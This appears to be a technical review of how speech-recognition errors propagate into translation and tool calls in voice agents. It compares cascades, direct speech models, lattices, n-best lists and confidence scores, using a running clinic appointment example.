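| Use of the judge's verdict | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the agent | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Blocks the result | 70.8% | 6.1% |

Without a judge, 74.0% of answers were wrong. Giving the judge only the evidence or only the power to block didn't help much. When the judge had the evidence but could only advise, agents still reported 77.4% of the counts it had flagged. A program that applied the arithmetic check itself and withheld failed counts reduced wrong answers to 1.7%, mostly by leaving the question unanswered rather than finding the right count.

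Agents in Zhang and colleagues' test could recover the right value by calling the tool again, but they often didn't. When an agent noticed a problem, it solved 66% of tasks if it called the tool again and 39% if it didn't. Telling three of the models to question every tool result made them notice more errors and repeat more calls, but their success rate rose only modestly. Some agents got the right evidence and then replaced it with their own assumption.

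Opinions differ on whether more capable models will correct more errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models defer to one another more and correct one another less. In Zhang and colleagues' single-agent test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept about 52% of their normal success rate after a silent error, compared with 39% for the open models.

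Agents noticed errors near the start of a workflow more often than later ones, perhaps because there was less other material in the record. But they solved only 31% of tasks with an early error, compared with 40% of tasks with a late one, because more of the remaining steps depended on the wrong value. There were only 13 late errors, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

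## Would a single model without a transcript avoid the problem?

A model that goes straight from sound to an action avoids errors from a wrong transcript, but it can still mishear. In recent tool-calling tests, the best models of this kind did about as well as comparable cascades.

Speech translation researchers call a system a direct model if it turns speech into its final output without first producing a transcript. The equivalent for agents is a speech language model, a large language model that takes in audio. It usually has an audio encoder, which converts sound into the kind of internal numbers the model uses to represent words.

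### What a direct model could gain

The clinic's recogniser gave "dos" a probability of 0.6 and passed it on. Suppose another patient says "dos" on a clear line, and the recogniser gives it 0.99. Both requests reach the translator as the same string. A direct model would receive two different recordings, so it could act on the clear one and ask about the other. It could also use the rest of the conversation to interpret the sound. If the first patient had mentioned that she would be away on the 12th, "doce" would be more likely.

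Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the potential gain as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y).

Here A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the right answer, and I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The gain can't be negative, because the recogniser makes the transcript from the audio and can't add information about the call that the audio lacks. An ideal direct model would therefore do at least as well as an ideal cascade. The gain is close to zero when the transcript contains everything the task needs, as with a clearly spoken factual question.

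A direct model could also use the tone that a transcript loses, as in Sperber and Paulik's question about cheese or jam. In Spanish, "La cita es el doce" (the appointment is on the 12th) becomes a question through intonation alone. If the recogniser leaves out the question mark, the clinic's agent could mistake a patient's question for a confirmation.

A direct model may also reply sooner, since it doesn't have to wait for a transcript. But it still has to choose one date, and the call `cancel_appointment(day=2)` doesn't show any doubt about that date, whether a direct model or a cascade writes it.

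### Why developers keep the transcript

Cascades have an advantage in training data, because recordings paired with translations are scarce. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on Spanish telephone conversations translated into English. With all 139,000 training sentences, a direct model scored 35.3 BLEU and a cascade 32.5. With half the data, the cascade led 26.5 to 24.7.

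They then kept all the data for recognition and text translation but gave the direct model only 35,000 recordings paired with translations. The direct model scored about 9 points below the cascade, which had used no such pairs. These models were small by current standards, but the result helps explain why direct translation took so long to catch up with cascades.

Each part of a cascade can also be replaced, and the transcript helps people trace errors. If the clinic's patient complains, staff can compare the recording with the transcript and see that the recogniser wrote "dos". With a direct model, they have only the recording and the tool call, so they can't easily tell whether the model misrecognised the date or recognised it correctly and then wrote the wrong one. They could run a separate recogniser on the recording, but its transcript may differ from what the agent recognised.

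A program can also check that the date in the tool call matches the transcript. This would catch a language model changing the date, but not the clinic's error, because there the transcript and the call have the same date.

### Designs between the two extremes

Developers don't have to choose between a plain cascade and a model with no transcript. Sperber and Paulik classify designs by what the translation step receives:

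| Design | What the translation step receives |
|---|---|
| Committed cascade | One transcript |
| Marginalising cascade | Several transcripts, weighted by probability |
| Committed triangle | One transcript and the audio |
| Marginalising triangle | Several weighted transcripts and the audio |
| Direct model | Only the audio |

A committed triangle would give the clinic's translator both "dos" and the recording. Sperber and Paulik argue that, with proper training, this design should never do worse than a plain cascade, because it has the recording as well as the same transcript. In 2020 they knew of nobody who had tried it with a written transcript.

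Instead of text, a speech recogniser can pass the translator its hidden representation, the internal numbers from which it would produce the words. Developers can then train the whole chain end to end, adjusting all its parts together to improve the final output. Such a system is still a committed cascade if the translator depends on a single interpretation of the speech.

Even a purely direct model can acquire some of a cascade's weaknesses through its training data. Recordings with translations are scarce, so developers often machine-translate the transcripts of existing recordings. Those translations can't reflect the speaker's intonation because the translation system receives only text, so training on them does little to teach a model to use intonation.

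### What happened when researchers altered the transcripts

Sperber and colleagues tested directly whether end-to-end training stops errors from spreading. They compared a cascade with three models whose recognition and translation parts they trained together. In the two-stage model, the translation part received the recogniser's internal state at each character of the transcript. In the attention-passing model, it received only a summary of the audio the recogniser was using at each character. In the third model, it received both.

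They ran each system with its own transcripts, with correct ones, and with its own transcripts after randomly changing, adding or deleting 10% of the content. They couldn't include the direct model because it produces no transcript. The table shows BLEU scores.

| System | Correct transcript | Own transcript | Own transcript with added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 58.2 | 32.5 | 25.7 |
| Two-stage | 56.6 | 34.4 | 28.8 |
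| Attention-passing | 40.7 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Both kinds of information | 58.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 |

The cascade's score changed the most, falling 6.8 points when the transcript got worse and rising 25.7 when it was correct. With the worse transcript, the model that passed on both kinds of information lost 6.2 points and the two-stage model lost 5.6, so end-to-end training doesn't by itself stop errors from spreading. The attention-passing model lost only 3.4 points because its translation part never received the recogniser's choice of words.

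A stage that ignores the transcript avoids its errors but also loses the benefit of a correct one. The attention-passing model gained little from a correct transcript, and with ordinary transcripts it scored 1.4 points below the model that also passed on the recogniser's state. The errors added to the transcripts were random, whereas real recognisers tend to confuse words that sound alike.

### Do speech language models make a transcript internally?

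A speech language model may work much like a cascade internally, even if this isn't visible from the outside. Billa tested this by comparing each of three open speech models with a cascade that combined the recogniser Whisper with the language model the speech model was built on. Sharing the language model matters because the two systems could otherwise give different answers just because their language models differed.

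Ultravox, one of the speech models, made nearly the same mistakes as its matching cascade. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of these shared errors the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the language model's classification. Other errors came from misrecognised speech, as in a question about a Canadian "mountie". Both systems misrecognised the word as "Amante" and, without that clue to the country, answered New York instead of Toronto.

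Qwen2-Audio agreed with its cascade much less, especially on whether a film review was positive. A speech model therefore doesn't have to work like a cascade, though Qwen2-Audio was less accurate than the cascades on every clean-audio task Billa used to compare their decisions.

Billa also removed from both models the internal information that best predicted the words in the audio. Their accuracy fell to almost zero. Removing the same amount of random information did much less damage on most tasks that needed only the words. Billa concludes that both models depend on an internal form of text. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy fell to zero even on questions with two possible answers, where guessing is right about half the time. The models had apparently stopped giving usable answers, so the procedure may have damaged their general ability to use language.

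### The largest comparison in speech translation

In *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) introduced a test suite called Hearing to Translate. They compared six speech language models with 12 cascades and four older direct systems across 16 benchmarks, 13 language pairs and nine conditions such as noise and strong accents. They scored most translations automatically.

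Cascades were the most reliable overall, but the two strongest speech models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them in several settings. Speakers of the languages also rated a sample of translations from one leading system of each kind on a scale of 0 to 100. The cascade averaged 81.7, Voxtral 80.4 and the older direct system 78.3. Voxtral left something out ten times and the cascade six. Those numbers are small, but a missing "not" could be serious for an agent.

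In a comparison where both designs used the same language model, the speech model did better. Qwen3-Omni scored 1.0 to 3.6 points higher than Whisper combined with Qwen3 on all seven standard measures, though cascades with other recognisers beat Qwen3-Omni on two of them. Some of the cascades' overall advantage may therefore come from their language models.

The results differed by condition:

- **Noise:** Background voices lowered every system's score by at least 38%. All but one of the speech models held up at least as well as the cascades. Papi and colleagues found that recognisers often invented text in noise, and that the language models, which had no audio to check it against, passed on the invention or made it worse.
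- **Names:** The evidence conflicts. The paper's discussion ranks cascades using the translation model Tower+ ahead of Qwen3-Omni, but a later table credits the best speech model with 74.5% of names and the best cascade with 65.1%. The choice of language model clearly mattered.
- **Disfluency:** Voxtral, the speech model DeSTA2 and cascades with Whisper coped best with stuttering and repeated words. Qwen2-Audio's score fell about five times as much as Voxtral's, although both use Whisper's audio encoder.
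- **Long speech:** DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio lost more than 90% of their score on whole talks, while Voxtral and several cascades lost almost nothing.

Except in noise, speech models differed more from one another than the best speech models did from the best cascades. A developer can't predict how well an agent will handle a stutter or a long call just from knowing that it takes in audio directly.

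Sperber and Paulik argue that avoiding committing early to a transcript should help most when the sound is poor, because a clean recording usually gives a correct transcript. The noise result fits this argument, but Billa found the opposite. When background voices were as loud as the speaker, a cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, and the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on two of the tasks. On film reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 behind.

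The type of task may explain the difference. Billa's systems only had to choose a category or an answer, which is often possible even when several words in the transcript are wrong, whereas a translation has to convey the whole sentence. An agent has to do both kinds of task. It may be able to tell from a poor transcript that a patient wants to cancel an appointment, but it also needs the exact date.

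Neither paper found much benefit from access to tone. In Billa's test of recognising emotions in television dialogue, a cascade was right 51.8% of the time, Gemini 51.9% and the three open speech models between 30.2% and 43.6%. Gemini detected sarcasm better than the cascade did, with 68.1% against 60.0%. The two models that Billa examined internally contained information about pitch and loudness but made little use of it. In Papi and colleagues' tests, most speech models translated emotional speech worse than cascades did, but the automatic scores used in those tests compare written texts, so they may not reward a translation for conveying the speaker's tone.

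Speed depended on the model as well as the design. Of the leading systems that Papi and colleagues timed, the two slowest were a cascade of Whisper paired with the language model Aya, and the speech model Qwen3-Omni. Voxtral was up to 33 times faster.

All the open models in the comparison had fewer than 32 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a proprietary model tested on some of the benchmarks, did about as well as the best of the open models. Larger and newer speech models may do better, but cascades built from newer parts may too.

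### From translation to tool calls

Translating speech well doesn't guarantee that a model can act on it. In *VoiceAgentBench*, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested tool calling with more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. Some requests needed one tool call, others needed several in the right order, and others came at the end of a conversation. The table shows how often the systems filled in the tool's arguments correctly, averaged across task types.

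| System | English | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | 39.2% |
| Whisper and Gemma 3 27B | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| KimiAudio 7B (speech model) | 57.6% | 28.2% |
| Whisper and Qwen3 8B | 56.3% | 35.4% |
| AudioFlamingo3 7B (speech model) | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (speech model) | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that cascades consistently outperform speech models. In English, however, KimiAudio did slightly better on average than the cascade closest to it in size. It scored higher on single calls and conversations but lower when it had to choose among tools or make several calls.

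The two weakest speech models failed largely for reasons unrelated to recognizing speech. Qwen2.5-Omni named the right tool for 83% of the English requests but wrote fewer than 2% of its calls in the required format. Jain and colleagues point out that developers train text models such as Qwen3 to use tools, but train most speech models mainly to understand audio and do simpler reasoning.

Safety training didn't carry over reliably to speech either. KimiAudio refused 52% of harmful requests in English but only 3% in the Indian languages. Whisper with Qwen3 8B refused 56% in English and 46% in the Indian languages.

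The results for Indian languages also show why replaceable parts are useful. In languages other than Hindi, Whisper's mistakes caused much of the cascades' loss of accuracy. In most of these languages, replacing Whisper with a recogniser built for Indian speech recovered roughly 40–55% of the accuracy lost to recognition errors, with no change to the language model. A developer using KimiAudio would have had to retrain it or wait for a better version.

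The benchmark had no background noise and no proprietary speech models. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) included newer proprietary models and found a much smaller gap. They used synthetic voices to read out 313 requests from a written test of tool calling. Each model received the requests as correct text, as a speech recogniser's transcript and as audio. The scores give partial credit for text values close in meaning to the correct ones.

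| Model | Correct text | Transcript (cascade) | Audio directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 58.9 | 60.4 |

The two designs were within 1.5 points of each other for every model, and differences this small could be due to chance. The choice of language model mattered more. Qwen3-32B, which takes only text, scored 70.7 on the correct text, 8.5 points more than Qwen3-Omni. Developers have more models to choose from with a cascade than with direct audio, because a cascade can use models that take only text.

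Taking in audio directly didn't prevent wrong values in tool calls. Laskar and colleagues examined cases in which a model made the right call from text but failed with audio. Wrong argument values were the most common fault for all three models, accounting for 57% of Gemini's failures, 54% of GPT-Realtime's and 40% of Qwen3-Omni's. Between 26% and 37% of each model's failures were wrong decisions about whether to use a tool, so recognizing speech more accurately might not be enough to close the gap between audio and text.

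Speech models are improving quickly, as their recent gains on τ-Voice show, but cascades may have improved too. Laskar and colleagues advise developers to compare both designs on their own tasks. Developers could also run the same requests as correct text to see how many of the failures are related to speech.

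## Which signals of doubt survive recognition and translation?

A recogniser can pass on its alternatives and confidence scores, but in experiments, the translators and language models that received them undid only a small part of the damage from recognition errors. The alternatives helped more reliably when they were given with their probabilities. Even less of this information about uncertainty reaches the translated text, because each score belongs to a word in the original language, and the translation may have no matching word.

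### Adding up the transcripts

*Speech translation* (Ney, 1999) analyses the link between recognition and translation, starting from the rule that a system should choose the most probable translation T given the audio X. That rule leads to the sum Σ P(T | S) × P(S | X) over all transcripts S, and the basic cascade keeps only one of its terms.

In the clinic's first call, the full sum and the single term gave the same wrong date, but they can also disagree. Suppose that another patient asks to cancel an appointment on the 12th, and that the recogniser finds three possible transcripts:

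| Transcript | Probability | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| cancele la cita del dos | 0.40 | Cancel the appointment on the 2nd |
| cancele la cita del doce | 0.35 | Cancel the appointment on the 12th |
| cancela la cita del doce | 0.25 | Cancel the appointment on the 12th |

"Cancele" is the polite form of the command and "cancela" the familiar one, but both translate into English as "cancel". Using only the most probable transcript leads to the 2nd, which is the wrong date. Summing over all the transcripts gives the 12th a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, which leads to the right date.

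Because the full sum is impractical, a common approximation is to translate only the top few transcripts and add the probabilities of those that share a translation. This requires several translations instead of one, and it can still fail if the list is too short. With only the top two transcripts in the example, the 2nd has the higher probability, 0.40 to 0.35. A system that considers all three transcripts but picks the single best pair of transcript and translation also chooses the 2nd.

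### What each format keeps

Recognisers can record their doubt in four main ways. The table shows what each would contain for this request.

| Format | Contents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One-best transcript with word confidences | "cancele la cita del dos", with 0.75 for "cancele" and 0.40 for "dos" | Doesn't mention "doce" |
| N-best list | The three transcripts and their probabilities | Repeats the words they share |
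| Lattice | The three transcripts as paths through a graph, with a probability at each branch | Ordinary text models can't read a graph |
| Confusion network | "cancele" 0.75 or "cancela" 0.25, then "la cita del", then "doce" 0.60 or "dos" 0.40 | Loses which words belong together |

Word confidences are the simplest signals to pass on, and many recognisers supply them. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) used scores from nine recognisers, including Amazon's and Google's. Some methods estimate confidence with a separate model. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) describes a small neural network that uses five numbers for each word: its score, the rank of its lowest-ranked token, the total scores of the words before and after it, and its number of tokens. A word's score can't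 directly show that the recogniser left out another word, so the scores may not reveal a missing "no".

An n-best list includes alternative readings, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If ten words in a long request each have two possible readings, there are 1,024 combinations, and a list of five or ten covers very few of them. A lattice can store them all with only ten extra words, because the paths share everything else. The lattices in one widely used set of Spanish telephone calls contain about 3.4 times as many words as the correct transcripts.

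A confusion network is a simplified lattice that lines up the competing words at each position and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. In the example it ranks "doce" above "dos", although the top transcript contains "dos". But it treats the choices at different positions as independent, so it also gives "cancela la cita del dos" a probability of 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, although the recogniser never produced that sentence.

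A lattice doesn't always contain alternative words. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) calculates token probabilities on a lattice restricted to the top transcript, so the paths differ only in when each token could have occurred in the audio.

### Why a translator hardly used the alternatives

In *Some Insights from Translating Conversational Telephone Speech*, Kumar, Post and colleagues (2014) measured how much a lattice improves translation. They translated Spanish telephone conversations into English with a phrase-based translator, using three successively better recognisers. The translator scored 62.7 BLEU on correct transcripts, and the table shows its scores on the recognisers' output.

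| WER of one-best transcripts | One-best transcript | Whole lattice | Most accurate path in the lattice | One-best, after training on recogniser output | Lattice, after training on recogniser output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.8% | 30.7 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| 37.0% | 33.5 | 33.2 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| 34.5% | 33.7 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 36.0 | 36.6 |

The lattices contained much better transcripts than the ones the recognisers ranked first. For the weakest recogniser, the most accurate path had a WER of 18.6%, less than half that of the top-ranked transcript, and translating it would have raised BLEU from 30.7 to 39.3. Passing on the whole lattice raised BLEU only to 30.9. For the other two recognisers, the lattice changed BLEU by −0.3 and +1.6 points.

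Finding the most accurate path requires knowing the correct transcript, so 39.3 was never a realistic target. Still, the translator achieved almost none of the possible gain. Kumar and colleagues call for closer integration of the two stages but don't test what went wrong.

One likely reason is that the recogniser had already ranked the correct words below the wrong ones. The translator could correct that ranking only by using what it had learned about phrases and fluent English. That can help when an error produces nonsense, but "the 2nd" is as fluent as "the 12th". Such translators also usually search for the single best path instead of adding up the probabilities of paths that share a translation, which is why the example above ended with the wrong date.

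The scores may also have been a problem. The recogniser stored separate scores for how well each word matched the sound and how well it fitted the surrounding words. The translator required a single probability-like weight, so the team had to convert the lattices first.

The third recogniser gives some evidence that scores matter. It only rescored the second recogniser's lattices, without searching the audio again for alternatives. The most accurate paths in both sets of lattices led to the same BLEU score of 42.5, but the effect of passing on the lattice went from −0.3 to +1.6. Better scores seem to have made much the same alternatives more useful, although a difference of this size could partly come from how the team tuned the translator.

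Training the translator on recogniser output helped more consistently, by 1.3 to 2.3 points. To obtain realistic errors, Kumar and colleagues split their training recordings into ten parts and transcribed each with a recogniser trained on the other nine. They paired the faulty Spanish transcripts with correct English translations. The most common substitution was "si" (if) for "sí" (yes), so the translator could learn that "si" often means "yes" in a transcript. Peitz, Wiesler and colleagues also trained on recogniser output in *Spoken Language Translation Using Automatically Transcribed Text in Training*.

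Such training teaches a translator which errors are typical, but it can't indicate how confident the recogniser was on a particular call or restore words missing from the transcript. Even the most accurate paths scored at least 20 points below the correct transcripts, so most of the loss came from errors that no path in the lattice corrected. These recognisers were poor by current standards, and the loss would be smaller with a better one.

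### Neural translators needed the scores too

Neural translators of the time read a sentence one word after another, so they couldn't take in a lattice, where a word may have several possible predecessors. In *Neural Lattice-to-Sequence Models for Uncertain Inputs*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2017) built a translator that can, by combining the internal states of all the words that could have come before. It also uses the recogniser's probabilities to give less weight to words the speaker probably didn't say, most importantly in attention, the step that decides how much each source word counts towards the next word of the translation.

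Two designs adapted the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer compares every word in its input with every other, but "dos" and "doce" can't both be what the patient said. Both designs therefore block comparisons between words that never occur on the same path. *Self-Attentional Models for Lattice Inputs* (Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, 2019) also reduces the influence of words that are unlikely to occur together. *Lattice Transformer for Speech Translation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adds the probabilities to the attention calculation in a similar way.

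All three systems translated the same test set of Spanish telephone calls, with a one-best WER of about 36%. The table shows BLEU scores.

| System | One-best transcript | Lattice without scores | Lattice with scores | Most accurate path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperber and colleagues, 2017 | 36.6 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Sperber and colleagues, 2019 | 37.4 | 37.5 | 38.7 | 47.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 38.5 | 37.9 | 39.2 | 46.9 |

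Without scores, the alternatives did not improve translation on this test set, and in two of the three systems they made it slightly worse. (In the middle row, the version without scores omitted the scores only from the part of the model that reads the lattice.) With scores, the lattice added 0.7 to 1.4 points. In the 2017 system, removing the scores from attention alone lowered BLEU from 38.0 to 36.3.

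This may be because the 2017 system spread its probability over more possible next words when it received a lattice without scores than when it received a single transcript. It was least uncertain when the lattice included scores. Alternatives without probabilities can therefore leave a translation system more uncertain than a single transcript does, even a wrong one.

On calls between friends and relatives, where the WER was about 65%, lattices raised the 2017 system's BLEU from 13.3 to 13.7 without confidence scores and to 14.1 with them. When Sperber and colleagues sorted all their test sentences by WER, they found that lattices made no difference to translations of the most accurate transcripts, and that confidence scores helped most at moderate error rates. At very high error rates the confidence scores added nothing, probably because a recogniser that gets most words wrong also produces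 unreliable ones.

Some of the corrections would matter to an agent. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the speaker said "pero" (but), the one-best transcript contained "perdón" (sorry), and the translation began "sorry, sorry" instead of "but in Peru". With the lattice, the translator could use "pero".

These gains closed only 8–17% of the gap between the one-best transcript and the most accurate path. Kumar and colleagues' older translator closed a similar share, 18%, with their third recogniser. Zhang and colleagues' plain transformer, given only one-best transcripts, scored higher than the 2017 system with full lattices. A developer could gain as much by replacing the translator as by passing on the recogniser's uncertainty.

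Lattices also made systems slower and harder to train. The 2017 system processed lattices about 75 times more slowly than plain sentences during training, but only 1.2 times more slowly when translating. The 2019 designs reduced training time considerably. A translator also has to train on lattices to use them well. When the 2017 system received lattices without that training, its BLEU score fell from 35.9 to 26.2, and its translations were often too long.

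### Several transcripts for an ordinary model

Most developers now start from a model that someone else trained on ordinary text, which makes lattices impractical. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty* (2023) reports that a lattice written out as text often exceeded its language model's 2,048-token limit. The paper instead used n-best lists, with each transcript on its own line followed by the recogniser's score for how unlikely it was.

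Listing alternative transcripts one after another can work about as well as using a confusion network. In *N-Best ASR Transformer* (2021), Ganesan, Bamdev and colleagues joined up to ten transcripts of each restaurant request with a separator, and a small language model, BERT, identified what the caller wanted. This method scored 87.8 on F1, a measure that balances missed and false answers, compared with 87.9 for an earlier system that fed confusion networks to BERT. With only 5% of the training data, it scored 83.9 and the earlier system 78.5, perhaps because a list of sentences is more like the text BERT first learned from. Ganesan and colleagues point out that the method also suits recognition services that don't provide their lattices. The service must still return alternative transcripts, and OpenAI's doesn't.

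Min, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When End-to-End is Overkill*, gave several candidate transcripts to a pretrained translator. They first examined how the choice of English transcript affected translation into Chinese. Of the recogniser's top five candidates, the first gave the translation with the highest BLEU score in only 45% of cases. The remaining 55% overstates how often the first candidate was wrong in a way that mattered, since a trivial difference in wording can change which translation scores highest.

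The correct words were often spread across several candidates. The first candidate contained 92.0% of the words in the correct transcript on average, the first five together 94.3%, and the first twenty 95.5%. More than half of the words missing from the first candidate were therefore missing from all twenty. In one case where the alternatives helped, the recogniser's first choice was "distributed lecture", and the correct word, "ledger", appeared further down the list.

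Min and colleagues' translator processes five candidate transcripts in parallel and averages its internal results before it chooses each word of the translation. Averaging alone raised BLEU only from 36.8 to 36.9. The candidates differ in length, so the same position may hold different parts of the sentence in each. With placeholders added to line up the shared words, the translator reached 37.3 after one pass through the training data. It scored 40.2 on correct transcripts.

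The average gives all five candidates equal weight, so it discards the recogniser's probabilities. Suppose the clinic's recogniser gives "dos" a probability of 0.90, and four variants with "doce" share the remaining 0.10. The 12th would then get 80% of the weight in the average, instead of 10%.

### Confusion networks in a prompt

In *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote confusion networks as text that a language model could read without special training. They separated competing words with a vertical bar, as in "did denver game|gain", and usually left out words with a probability below 0.3. The request in the table above would become "cancele la cita del dos|doce".

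The test used 4,800 spoken questions, each about a written passage that contained the answer. The recogniser had a word error rate of about 20%. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 gave exactly the right answer.

| Version of the question | No worked example in the prompt | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| One-best transcript | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| Confusion network, unlikely words removed | 35.3% | 44.7% |

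Without an example, the confusion network did worse than the one-best transcript, even though the prompt explained the bar that separates alternative words. When that explanation was missing and unlikely words were kept, accuracy fell to 21.0% in one version. With one worked example, the network gained 1.7 percentage points over the one-best transcript, which Everson and colleagues note closes 81% of the gap to the best transcript in the n-best list. By F1, which counts shared words, the gain was only 0.3 points and closed about 14% of the gap.

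The smaller models did worse with confusion networks. BLOOMZ-3B, with 3 billion parameters, fell from 27.1% to 24.3% with a worked example. GPT-3.5 is old, and newer models may handle the notation better.

The format also can't show that a word may not have been spoken at all, so it couldn't convey doubt about whether a patient said "no". It drops the probabilities of the words that remain, so "dos|doce" looks the same whether the odds are even or two to one. It sometimes removes correct words. For "what do these teachers not do", the one-best transcript was perfect, but the network turned the end of the question into "knocked to due", and GPT-3.5 answered "knock". When more than about 70% of the words in a question were wrong, the one-best transcript was the better input.

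An agent might benefit from such a prompt even if its accuracy doesn't improve, because "dos|doce" identifies exactly what to ask the patient. Everson and colleagues tested only answers and the classification of requests, so their results don't show whether a model would ask.

### Probabilities and warnings

A developer can also tell a language model that the transcript may contain errors. The sample prompt in *EVA-Bench* does this, and advises the agent to ask the caller to repeat anything that doesn't make sense. That may help with garbled requests, but not with errors that still make sense, such as a wrong date in "Cancel the appointment on the 2nd."

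*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* measured how a general warning, which does not indicate which words to doubt, affected three models in noisy conditions. With the warning, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 0.7 percentage points for one model and 3.5 for another, and rose by 0.6 for the largest.

Word confidences do give that information. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) used a language model to correct transcripts of people whose speech is hard to recognise. On one test set, correction without confidences raised the word error rate (WER) from 10.8% to 20.0%, because the model changed many words that had been right. When the model was given a confidence for each word, WER was 10.6%.

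The confidences prevented a lot of harm but barely improved on the uncorrected transcripts. A simpler method that used confidences to filter the corrections did nearly as well, with a word error rate (WER) of 10.7%. On a second test set, confidences lowered the WER of the corrected transcripts from 10.6% to 9.5%, but on a third they raised it from 4.7% to 5.0%.

A recogniser can also pass its probabilities to a language model without converting them to text. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. In *LegoSLM* (2025), the recogniser gives every token a probability at each moment of the audio, and the system uses these probabilities as weights to average the language model's embeddings. If "doce" had 0.6 and "dos" 0.4, the language model would receive a blend of 60% "doce" and 40% "dos". The method works for both recognition and speech translation.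 It keeps the alternatives and their weights, including those that an n-best list would cut off. But the language model needs training to interpret these blends, and developers need access to the internal workings of both models, which most commercial services don't offer.

### Why confidence doesn't carry over to translated words

Copying each source word's confidence to the matching word of the translation can put the doubt on the wrong words. In the three-transcript example, "cancele" has a confidence of 0.75, so "Cancel" would look somewhat doubtful. But all three transcripts lead to "Cancel", and the only doubt that survives translation is about the date. Adding up the probabilities of the translations that contain a given word or phrase gives the right result here, 1.00 for "Cancel" and 0.60 for "the 12th".

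Source and translated words also don't match one to one. *Disentangling ASR and MT Errors in Speech Translation* (Le, Lecouteux and Besacier, 2017) gives the example of the French phrase "les chirurgiens de los angeles ont dit" (the surgeons of Los Angeles said). The recogniser wrote "on" instead of "ont", which sounds almost the same, and the translator produced "it is said", so one wrong French word led to two wrong English words.

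The number of errors can grow or shrink during translation. In one of Le and colleagues' sentences, five recognition errors led to 14 wrong words in the translation, partly because "frey est né" (Frey was born) had become "ferait aimé" (roughly, "would do loved"). In another, eight recognition errors led to only two wrong words, because many of them, such as a singular for a plural, made little difference in English.

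Le and colleagues compared two ways of detecting wrong words in the translation. The first calculates separate confidence scores from the recogniser's evidence and the translator's. It transfers the recogniser's scores to the matching English words, then multiplies the two scores with equal weight. The second gives all the evidence to a single classifier, which learns how to combine it.

They tested both methods on 4,050 recordings with two recognisers, using the F-measure, a balanced score like F1, averaged here over correct and wrong words. With the weaker recogniser, the single classifier scored 64.9% and the multiplied confidences 58.1%. With the better recogniser, the figures were 64.2% and 53.7%. Multiplying worked poorly at the standard threshold for calling a word wrong because the two confidences behaved very differently as that threshold changed. A carefully chosen threshold would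 have narrowed the gap.

### Was it the recogniser or the translator?

An agent that suspects an error would also benefit from knowing which step caused it. If the recogniser transcribed the date incorrectly, asking the patient to repeat it may help. But if the translator mishandled a correct transcript, the patient could repeat the same words and get the same wrong translation.

Le and colleagues labelled each wrong word by also translating the correct transcript and comparing the two translations. They tried two rules:

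- **Matching errors:** If the wrong word matches a word that is also wrong in the translation of the correct transcript, the translator is to blame. Otherwise the recogniser is.
- **Subtraction:** If the wrong word is absent from the translation of the correct transcript, the recogniser is to blame. Otherwise the translator is.

The two rules can attribute the same error to different stages. Given the correct French phrase, the translator produced "have said", while the reference translation was "said". Given the misrecognised phrase, it produced "it is said". Both rules attribute "it" to the recogniser. The first attributes "is" to the translator, because "is" replaced "have", which was already wrong. The second attributes "is" to the recogniser, because "is" appeared only after the recognition error. Both attributions are defensible, since each stage made a mistake at that point.

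Over the whole test set, the choice of rule made a modest difference:

| Recogniser | Rule | Words wrong because of recognition | Words wrong because of translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER 17.4% | Matching errors | 14.5% | 14.9% |
| WER 17.4% | Subtraction | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| WER 12.5% | Matching errors | 11.9% | 15.5% |
| WER 12.5% | Subtraction | 13.6% | 13.8% |

Switching to the better recogniser reduced recognition errors by about 3 percentage points under either rule and changed translation errors by 1 point or less. This is what should happen if the labels are roughly right, because the translator stayed the same.

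Both rules need a correct transcript and a corrected translation, so developers can use them to study past errors but not to guide an agent during a call. Le and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the labels from the evidence available at the time. Its F-measure was 42–44% for recognition errors and only 14–17% for translation errors. It was better at identifying the source of the errors it detected. With the weaker recogniser, it correctly attributed 86% of the detected recognition errors but only 56% of the detected translation errors.

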